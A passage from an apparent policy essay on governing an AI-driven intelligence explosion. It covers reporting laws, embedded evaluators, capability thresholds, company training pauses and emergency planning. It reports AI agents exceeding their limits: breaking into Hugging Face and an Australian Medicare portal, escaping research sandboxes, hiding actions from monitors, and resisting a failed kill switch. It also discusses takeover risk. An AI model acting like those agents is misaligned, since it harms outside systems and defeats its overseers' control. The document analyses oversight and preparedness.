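The paper does not propose a number or a unit for this limit, and choosing a unit is difficult. Suppose a government used the ECI and allowed 3.5 points a quarter, about the recent pace. A company could stay under the limit by testing its best model badly or by splitting a large advance between two releases. A limit on training compute would be easier to check, but it would miss improvements in algorithms, which drive the kind of explosion the paper warns about. A speed limit could therefore work only once an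 auditor can see how a company's unreleased models perform.

### What companies have to report by law

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* finds that existing reporting laws either cover AI research inside companies poorly or don't specify which indicators to report. The main laws on the most advanced models differ in speed and in penalties:

| | EU: AI Act | California: Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | New York: RAISE Act |
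|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

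For a company with $20 billion in yearly sales, the largest European fine would be $600 million, while a single Californian fine would be $1 million, or 0.005% of sales. A fine that small would not deter a company that expects to gain months on its rivals by breaking a rule. The Californian law may still work through publicity, because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

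California's law has the most direct rules on models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use, normally every three months. But a company can write an accurate summary without disclosing how much of its research is done by AI. The duties in the EU's AI Act generally begin when a company puts a model on the European market, so it is debatable how far they apply to a model that never leaves the company.

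Requirements for outside checks are even weaker. California's law requires companies to describe how they use outside evaluators but does not require an audit. The EU's voluntary code of practice calls for independent evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions.

The definition of an incident can leave gaps too. In California, an AI system that escapes control counts as an incident if it causes death or injury, and deception of the developer counts if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone does not clearly fit either description.

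Reporting has the widest support of any policy among experts. The 25 AI researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed were split over regulatory "red lines", but almost all favoured more transparency. Someone who expects AI progress to stall can support a reporting rule in the hope that the reports will show that it has.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers some of the same ground, but a company that ignores it risks embarrassment and no penalty. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" and that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord has still had some effect, since both Anthropic and OpenAI cited it when they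 announced their evaluators.

Governments can also use older legal powers. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has begun investigating the industry. In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counts 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", including the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A court can impose penalties far more serious than bad publicity, but a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and a company may release several generations of models before the judgment.

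### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm while a company is still training it or using it internally. Testing a finished model also reveals little about the company's monitoring, and the model may detect that it is being tested. Apollo sells such evaluations, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the July break-in supports it, because it happened during development and no test of a finished model could have caught it.

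In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this. By the end of November both companies had evaluators under contract, on different terms:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture |
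| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Narrow scope, and needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months, with restrictions on what it may publish from talks with staff |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers only that run at first |
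| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

A fourth group at OpenAI, Transluce, looks for gaps in the company's own tests of whether models behave as intended.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the closest to the original promise. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to these publicly without revealing what they cover. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help attackers or competitors if published, so evaluators see it and report their conclusions.

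OpenAI's terms are tighter. Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and only two of the four groups seem able to talk to staff. If an employee approaches Apollo without prior approval, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that assessors can ask to speak to more people (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

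The rule on interviews matters because employees often know about problems that no document records. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of the rule, which lets Apollo publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something is missing, but not how serious it is.

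Employees also have to feel free to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Nobody outside the company can yet tell who is right, but one of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to evaluators. If that is true, evaluators will learn less, whether or not the dismissals were justified.

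Evaluators' financial ties to the companies they assess are another weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and Anthropic has named Accenture, a consulting firm, as one. Anthropic pays Accenture and already runs a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter by a group of evaluators arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Non-profit groups that pay for their own work avoid this conflict, but they are small, and a company can decline to renew their access.

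Even limited access has produced results that the companies did not have. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness that affected the safeguards on its working systems. The two groups had not checked the repairs, so the public still has to rely on OpenAI's statement.

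### Choosing the threshold

The idea of tying safeguards to findings became widely known through *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, which Holden Karnofsky published in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs research institute. Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, proposed that developers commit to having protections Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delaying release or development if those protections are not ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to secure it against theft and stop users from getting such help.

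People who disagree about the future of AI can accept the same commitment to put safeguard Y in place if a model reaches capability X. A sceptic who thinks that AI will never reach X expects to pay nothing. The commitment also spares developers the cost of guarding against dangers that today's models don't pose. But the sceptic pays nothing only if Y is cheap to prepare. If Y takes two years to build, someone has to start paying for it well before anyone finds X in a model.

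A threshold must be set below the dangerous level of capability, because testing models and building safeguards take time. Suppose that a company tests its models every three months and needs another six months to put a safeguard in place. In the worst case, a model crosses the threshold just after a test, and nine months pass before the safeguard works. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(9/4), or about 4.8, over those nine months. To have the safeguard ready when models can do a 40-hour dangerous task, the company would need to set its threshold at about 8 hours. It could set a higher threshold only if it were willing to pause until the safeguard was ready.

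Companies also have to translate general concerns into specific tests, and those tests have changed. In spring 2025, Anthropic planned to add security protections if a model could fully automate the role of an entry-level researcher at the company or speed up development too much, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. Its later threshold measures progress across the whole field and is met if AI compresses two years of past progress into one. Claude's lead role in 26% of the company's research is not enough to determine whether a model has met either threshold. In such cases the company has to use its own judgment, and METR has found one such judgment poorly supported.

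Changing a threshold is often reasonable, because the people who wrote the first ones knew little about the models they were writing for. But a company rewrites it just as the old version is about to constrain it. In 2023 Anthropic committed to defining its fourth safety level before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that its policy by then only outlined the fourth level, without the detailed warning signs included in the original commitment. Anthropic called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. That revision was public, but readers had to open a marked-up copy of the policy to see that the commitment had been removed.

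### OpenAI's "Critical" model and its training pauses

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI faced the most serious test so far of a threshold a company had set for itself. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, classes a model as "Critical" in cybersecurity if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The policy requires safeguards for such a model during development, not only at release.

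On 18 August OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that preliminary evidence suggested its next model, Astra, might meet this threshold. The company had slowed its training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, according to its *Path to Astra*. Two days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra in a version that refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and kept the full capabilities for a small group of testers.

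OpenAI held back training or a release four times between August and October:

| What OpenAI held back | Reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for models close to release | The July break-in and early signs that Astra was "Critical" | Resumed after two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Began on 28 August |
| Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | Resumed on 1 October |
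| The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |

OpenAI kept its promise in that the finding led to restrictions, and it stopped work it could legally have continued. This is evidence that a company under competitive pressure will sometimes stop. But OpenAI also ran and interpreted the tests, chose the safeguards and decided when they were good enough. The longest halts followed incidents in which AI agents had already escaped their limits. If the threshold alone had prompted OpenAI to act, some of those incidents might not have happened.

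The way OpenAI ended its September pause illustrates the problem. It set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments, and they found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company repaired what they found and tightened its networks, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that it barred internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's subsequent statement that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that take more effort, and a regulator would have wanted to know how much effort they would take and whether anyone outside OpenAI had tried to find them.

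The pause was also too short to set OpenAI back much. If it had delayed all of OpenAI's work by 11 days, then with a doubling time of four months its models' time horizons would have been about 6% shorter on any given date. A six-month delay would have made them nearly two-thirds shorter. So the events of autumn 2026 show that a leading company will give up 11 days, and perhaps a product launch. They don't show whether it would give up half a year while its rivals kept going. Anthropic has already said what it would do in that situation.

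### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its policy a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic committed instead to publishing safety plans and regular risk reports.

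There is some logic to withdrawing a commitment to stop development at a threshold. If a careful company stops alone and the others carry on, the most advanced models will come from less careful companies, and the careful one will have less money for safety research and less influence over the rules. If keeping the commitment would make the world more dangerous, it is a bad commitment, and withdrawing it openly is better than breaking it in a crisis.

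Yet the new condition defeats most of the promise's purpose. Only one company at a time can have a significant lead over all the others, so if every company adopted the condition, at most one would have to pause at a time. None would have to pause in a close race, when the pressure to release an unsafe model is strongest.

Anthropic did stop some work after dropping its promise to pause. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post from August 2026, described a halt to outside cyber evaluations and a pause of several weeks for the company's riskier training environments. A company may therefore pause without having promised to, and a promise does not guarantee a pause. But outsiders cannot plan around a voluntary pause, and a rival has no reason to match one it did not expect.

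California's law requires a company to follow its published safety framework, and the company can be fined for breaking it. But the company may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Such a law can prevent secret violations, but legislators would have to write the minimum standard themselves to prevent a company from lowering its standards when competition increases.

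### Proposals to slow down together

If companies drop promises because their rivals have not made them, the obvious remedy is for several companies to make the same promises together. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, called for embedded evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic could begin only the first on its own.

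Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to head safety at the US government's AI agency, goes further. In lectures introduced in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he argues that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and institutions to stop later, when stopping will matter most. He thinks that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip. This is one person's judgment, with no past cases to check it against. The argument about timing does not depend on the exact figure, because a company that has never practised a controlled slowdown, with outsiders checking it, is unlikely to manage one during an acceleration.

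The usual objection is that rivals will not join. Its force depends on what a company loses by being the only one to stop. Suppose that a company gains 2 if it and its rival both pause, loses 3 if it pauses alone, gains 1 if only the rival pauses, and gains nothing if neither does. If q is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is the better choice when

2q − 3(1 − q) > q

which means that q has to be above 75%. Now suppose that inspectors would discover cheating early, so that the company could resume quickly and lose only 0.5. The condition becomes

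2q − 0.5(1 − q) > q

and q has to be above only a third. The numbers are invented, but they show that verification helps even between parties who don't trust each other, by making misplaced trust less costly. The calculation also assumes that each side wants the joint pause. It does nothing about a rival who thinks that the danger is imaginary.

A harder objection is that nobody could verify compliance. New data centres are large and use a great deal of power, so a limit on building them is comparatively easy to check. But a software-driven acceleration can happen on existing computers. Inspectors would need to know whether a cluster of chips is being used to answer customers' questions or to run automated AI researchers, and both jobs may use the same model on the same machines. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* therefore recommends developing verification tools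 before any treaty exists, as well as closer oversight of data centres that run automated research. A cap on total computing power would be cruder, because it would slow ordinary use as well as research, but inspectors could check it without reading anyone's code.

Open-weight models limit how long a pause can last without wider participation. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier, as AISI estimated for cyber tasks, they would roughly catch up during a six-month pause that only the leading companies observed. The pause could still be worthwhile if those companies used it to repair security flaws. A longer pause would require governments to agree in every country with a serious developer, above all the United States and China.

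Delay also has a downside, since the 22 researchers themselves expect that faster progress could bring medical cures forward by years. This is a strong argument against a long general slowdown, but a much weaker one against a narrow slowdown. For instance, a rule against using AI to build more capable AI would still let companies use existing models in medicine, though it would delay any discoveries that require the next models.

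Some critics fear a pause on AI research as much as the dangers it is meant to prevent, because whoever can order one gains power over the most valuable companies in the world. The 22 researchers give the example of a government that slows research at every company except the one it favours. Agreements among the companies carry a similar risk, because a few large firms that jointly decide how fast to improve their products look very much like a cartel, whatever their motives. Rules that apply to every developer above a stated capability, with public reasons and an expiry date for each order, would make abuse harder. Legislators would need time to write such rules, which is an argument for drafting them before they are needed.

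By the end of November 2026, OpenAI had long since resumed training, and the leading companies had no joint limit on the pace of development. Only one of the three steps in Amodei's essay, the use of embedded evaluators, had begun. According to CNA, AI companies present these evaluators as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing it down, although Amodei had proposed them as the start of a slowdown.

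## Emergency plans and protections that work across forecasts

Some developers have no outside evaluators, and evaluators can miss a dangerous model, so societies also need ways to limit harm when prevention fails. Bengio and colleagues call this resilience, which they define as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm.

A hospital can resist an attack on its computers by keeping its software updated. If attackers get in anyway, it can absorb the attack by treating patients from paper records, recover by restoring its systems from backups, and adapt by closing the gap that let them in. Paper records and backups are equally useful whether the attacker is a criminal or an AI agent acting on its own, so the hospital can prepare without knowing which forecast of AI progress is right.

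Resilience also affects how much a country gains from AI. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that damaging incidents may become a lasting feature of economies that rely on AI agents. A country that copes well with them can use AI more widely than one that has to shut systems down after every failure.

### One measure for each of four dangers

The lead times in this table are rough estimates.

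| Danger | Measure | Who has to act | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Disconnect outdated systems and move their data | The agencies and companies that run them | Hours to disconnect, months to replace |
| A new disease | Stockpile respirators for essential workers | Health ministries and hospitals | Several months to a year |
| Job loss | Income support that expands automatically when unemployment rises | Legislatures and benefit agencies | One to three years |
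| Loss of control over an AI system | Tested ways to stop AI agents | AI developers and data centre operators | Weeks to months |

A break-in in Australia supports disconnecting old systems. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents broke into an outdated portal for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Staff took the portal offline the day they confirmed the weakness in September, and the minister responsible asked for the data to move to a better protected site, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Disconnecting the portal prevents further break-ins over the internet, but it happened three months after the first one. Agencies need to find such systems before attackers do, and AI can help. In October security researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language, and the Australian government took several websites down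 to repair them.

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help untrained people make biological weapons. Respirators, which are close-fitting masks, work against airborne germs that nobody has identified yet, so they can protect people while a vaccine is being developed. In 2020 the first widely used vaccines against COVID-19 arrived about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. An N95 respirator has to filter at least 95% of the particles in a standard test. People get less protection when they wear one loosely or take it off to eat, and trials comparing respirators with surgical masks among health workers have had mixed results. The case for buying early is clearer, because many countries ran short when every country tried to buy masks at once in 2020.

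A government can pay income support quickly if the rules and software exist beforehand. In 2020, Germany already had a scheme that pays part of people's wages when employers cut their hours, and it covered about six million workers at its peak that spring. Some American states had to add new benefits to decades-old computer systems, and many people waited weeks for money. Most of the German workers, however, went back to their old jobs. People whose jobs AI takes over may have no old job to return to, so income support would give them time but would not replace the lost work.

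The evidence on stopping AI agents is thin and partly discouraging. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions a startup that paused testing after its "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. Developers should test their stop controls under realistic conditions before relying on them. Even a working switch is not enough if someone, or the agent itself, has copied the model to other computers. Partly for this reason, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends better protection for models' parameters.

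### What an emergency plan has to settle

Stockpiles and switches are of little use if nobody knows who should use them and when. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US federal government, borrows its approach from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts prepare for threats whose nature and timing they don't know. An emergency plan for AI has to cover detection, notification, authority to act, technical means, public communication and rehearsal.

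Detection comes first, and it affects how disruptive the response will be. The Japan AI Safety Institute bases its incident response guide on the premise that "incidents are inevitable". It warns that an organization that cannot tell how far an AI incident has spread may suspend far more than it needs to. With good records of what each agent did, the organization can switch off only the affected part.

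Someone then has to tell the people who can act. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing, a continuous exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority. An emergency plan needs incident reporting, with a named recipient who is on duty at all hours, because a company could otherwise meet its duty to notify by sending an email that nobody reads.

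The plan also has to name who may declare an emergency. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* describes this as the harder part, especially when an incident crosses borders. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes eight criteria for officials to apply in sequence, and stresses that officials have to escalate early enough for countries to contain the incident together.

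Early escalation means accepting false alarms. Suppose that treating a minor incident as an emergency costs 1, and treating a real emergency as minor costs 50. If p is the chance that the incident is a real emergency, officials should escalate when

50 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

which means whenever p is above about 2%. On those invented numbers, a well-run system would raise dozens of false alarms for every real emergency if most incidents were close to the threshold. Officials who get blamed for each false alarm will set a higher threshold than this.

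International bodies can prepare some of the response without a new treaty. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, suggests extending the crisis arrangements of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, to cover financial shocks caused by AI. Governments would still have to agree beforehand on who contacts the board and what information to share.

Authority to stop an AI system is of little use without the technical means to do so. If a minister orders a company to shut down a group of agents, the company has to know which computers they run on, how to cut them off, and whether any copies exist elsewhere. It should also keep its records, because investigators will need them to find out whether the shutdown worked.

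Planners can easily neglect communication because it seems less urgent than containment. In seven games that the American research institute RAND ran between June 2025 and April 2026, players responded to a fictional Chinese campaign that exploited American anger about AI and job losses. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that players concluded the hostile messages succeeded because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. A government that conceals a minor incident to avoid alarm may therefore find it harder to calm people during a major one.

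Rehearsal tests the other five parts of an emergency plan at almost no cost. A drill at three in the morning can reveal that nobody answers the emergency number, or that two agencies each expect the other to take charge.

### Government plans and exercises in 2025 and 2026

China was early to include AI in its emergency planning, and its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) interprets this as a sign that the authorities take catastrophic AI risks seriously. Listing AI incidents gives officials a reason to prepare, but they still need procedures for dangers that have little in common with earthquakes.

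Australia's National AI Plan, published in December 2025, assigns major AI incidents to the country's general crisis management framework. *Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, adds that the government "will consider" how the framework handles AI harms, so that agencies know their roles. Using an existing framework saves time because officials already know it, but the plan left agencies' roles in AI incidents to be decided later.

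The United States took longer to produce more detailed guidance. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for adding AI to existing methods of incident response (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*). NIST held a workshop on the subject in May 2026. On 16 October, about 15 months after the action plan, it published ten practices with two security agencies. If models' time horizons doubled every four months, they grew more than thirteenfold over those 15 months.

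The advice is still useful. It defines a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident, while the AI system is the source of a control incident. The advice also covers near-misses and recommends that developers assume agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in their controls.

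The ten practices are voluntary, and NIST wrote them mainly for organizations that train or test AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists notifying the government among the recommended steps. A hospital or foreign agency that learns of a break-in is not the main audience, so it needs its own plan.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials made decisions as cabinet members in a simulated crisis involving AI. Such exercises can show ministers which powers they lack, but they do not test whether a real warning would reach ministers, because the organizers tell the participants about the crisis.

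RAND's two-hour games, which had a similar format, exposed gaps between federal and state authorities, and players often could not tell who was behind an attack in time to respond. These findings show where experienced people expect trouble in one scenario written by the organizers, but they are not evidence of how likely that scenario is.

AI companies hold exercises too. OpenAI has confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios, and Tom's Hardware, citing the news site Axios, reports that companies' planning includes how to educate Congress after a disaster. Companies and governments would have to work together in a real emergency, and separate exercises don't test how well they would do that.

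### How the warnings travelled in two incidents

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. Although about 700 agents took part, by METR's count, OpenAI did not find out until 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. It then moved to contain them. These dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage.

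The break-in led OpenAI to pause some training and to review the past behaviour of its agents. The review uncovered the Medicare incident, which had happened three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament:

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the access |
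|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent gained access to the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirmed the weakness, told the Australian Signals Directorate and took the portal offline | 88 |
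| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber coordinator learned of it | 92 |

Detection took at least as long as all the later steps combined. More than half of the 92 days passed before OpenAI's record of 12 August, although its security team may have known somewhat earlier. OpenAI then waited about 29 days to tell Services Australia, and the news took nine more days to reach the prime minister's office.

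If the law had required OpenAI to report the incident within 72 hours of recording it, the warning would have arrived about 26 days earlier, but still 57 days after the access. Faster detection could have helped more. If OpenAI had found the incident within three weeks, it would have known before the attack on Hugging Face that its agents could break into outside systems. It is uncertain whether OpenAI would have acted on a minor incident in time, but reports of near-misses can provide this kind of early warning.

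OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 in the morning to an address for public tip-offs, and nobody at Services Australia saw it for almost 36 hours. A weekend then delayed the checks. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's Sam Altman about a week before the email. So the government and OpenAI were in contact at a senior level, but nobody had set up a channel for reporting incidents.

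Services Australia handled the technical side better. Its executives discussed the effects of taking the portal offline and had it disconnected within hours of confirming the weakness. The decision was fairly easy because the portal mainly served researchers. Disconnecting the system that pays for people's medical care would have needed approval from much more senior people, and perhaps a longer debate.

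The agency rated the incident as low-impact, which was reasonable judging by the data alone, because OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. But the rating probably also delayed the news. On the ninth day, an adviser to the minister asked whether the AI Safety Institute had been involved, partly because "we will get asked when they were advised". The agency had not told the institute. An AI agent that breaks into a government system without instructions is important news even when it finds only statistics. The American definition of a control incident would help here because it depends on what the agent did as well as how much damage resulted.

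Officials also improvised their communication. Staff in the minister's office worried that OpenAI might announce the incident before the government was ready, and the agency's head of information security planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Such an agreement can prevent confusion for a few days, but it would be harmful if it lasted, because other organizations may have the same weakness.

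In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans a new AI regulator, a requirement to report incidents quickly, and independent model testing by the AI Safety Institute, with legislation due in 2027. Companies that report on time are expected to receive some protection from penalties, which would reduce the incentive to keep quiet. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes the head of the Australian Computer Society, Prins Ralston, who asked where the people to do this work would come from. The full review is not public, so outsiders cannot judge whether the recommendations address the delays inside government as well as those at OpenAI.

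The same delays would be dangerous in a more serious case. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly discovered flaw and now take about ten hours. He didn't explain how anyone had measured this. If it is even roughly right, the 36 hours that the email went unread would give attackers more than enough time to exploit a new flaw.

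### Preparing for slow change or for an explosion

Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience because they expect society to have time to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing products and from the slow process by which people and organizations learn to use them. A sudden advance in methods would barely speed up the later steps. After Edison opened his first central power station, nearly 40 years passed before electricity clearly raised productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work.

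Narayanan and Kapoor find that adoption of AI is slow too. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such failures, and the rules that follow them, to keep slowing adoption. For example, after automated trading contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced new automatic trading halts.

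The main policy advice in *AI as Normal Technology* is to reduce uncertainty about AI and build resilience against catastrophes. Narayanan's presentation of the same title gives the advice as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." The paper warns that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, researchers at the institute Forethought, start from nearly the opposite expectation. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI able to do research could bring a century of technological progress within a few years. If a century's progress took ten years, a law that took three years to pass would come after thirty years' worth of change.

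MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some decisions about an intelligence explosion can't be put off until AI can help make them. They are responding to the many people who think the only problem that matters now is making sure advanced AI does what people want, because AI can then solve the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a problem may arise before AI is good enough to help, that the best solution may be available only early on, and that people may not use AI's advice when it matters. Their examples of the problems ahead include new weapons, AI that helps a small group seize power, and the legal status of AI systems that might deserve moral consideration.

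Planners can use this argument to decide what to defer. Designing a vaccine against an unknown virus can wait for better AI, since nobody can do it today, but respirators need to be stockpiled now if the virus may come first. Rules against government abuse of advanced AI may also be easier to agree on now, while no party knows whether it will be in power when the technology arrives. But a detailed legal code written now for AI systems that nobody yet understands could turn out badly, and later advice might be much better.

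Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence strengthens the case for starting some of this work early, even if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about an explosion. If organizations change slowly however clever AI becomes, AI will do least to speed up training inspectors, replacing old computer systems and passing laws. Both views therefore support better computer security, incident reporting, emergency drills and protection against pandemics. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that their policy conclusions may be right, but for the opposite reason. It argues that if AI is not normal, slowing one's own defences while adversaries speed up their attacks is especially dangerous.

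The two views differ over what else to do. MacAskill and Moorhouse think preparation should include rules for a world with superintelligent AI, some of which are needed now. Narayanan and Kapoor see little use in planning that far ahead, which they compare to trying to predict electricity or computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. They also want AI to spread, so that more people benefit and learn to manage its failures, whereas someone who fears an intelligence explosion may prefer that few people control the most capable models.

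The incidents of 2026 count against one part of the slow view, Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks come mainly from deploying AI and much less from developing it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, and the one that entered the Medicare portal was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of a public model. One can reply that the Medicare incident did little harm, and that a company that lets an internal agent use the internet has in effect deployed it. Even so, slow adoption by customers would not have prevented either incident. Criminals also don't have to wait for hospitals and banks to adopt AI, and if attackers adopt it faster than careful organizations do, the gap between them could grow.

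### If progress accelerates sharply

Resilience could be too weak to matter if AI advanced very fast. A simple model shows how quickly its benefits could run out. Suppose that the yearly loss from cyberattacks is

L = A × s × D × T

where A is the number of attacks, s the share that succeed, D the damage per day, and T the number of days until recovery. If better defences halve s, emergency procedures halve D, and good backups halve T, the loss falls to an eighth. But if AI doubles the number of attacks every four months, they increase eightfold in a year and the loss returns to its old level. If the number doubles every month, that takes only three months.

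Each halving therefore gains one doubling time, which becomes shorter as progress speeds up. The model is too pessimistic in leaving out defenders' own use of AI, and too optimistic in including growth in the number of attacks but not in their skill. Either way, resilience gives governments time for other measures, including a slowdown.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control of an AI system is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. When control can be regained, an emergency plan can reduce the harm. For example, if a government had to disconnect large parts of the internet, hospitals that had practised working offline would cope far better. When control cannot be regained, only work done beforehand can help. Gruetzemacher therefore calls for immediate investment to limit what an escaped AI system could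 attack.

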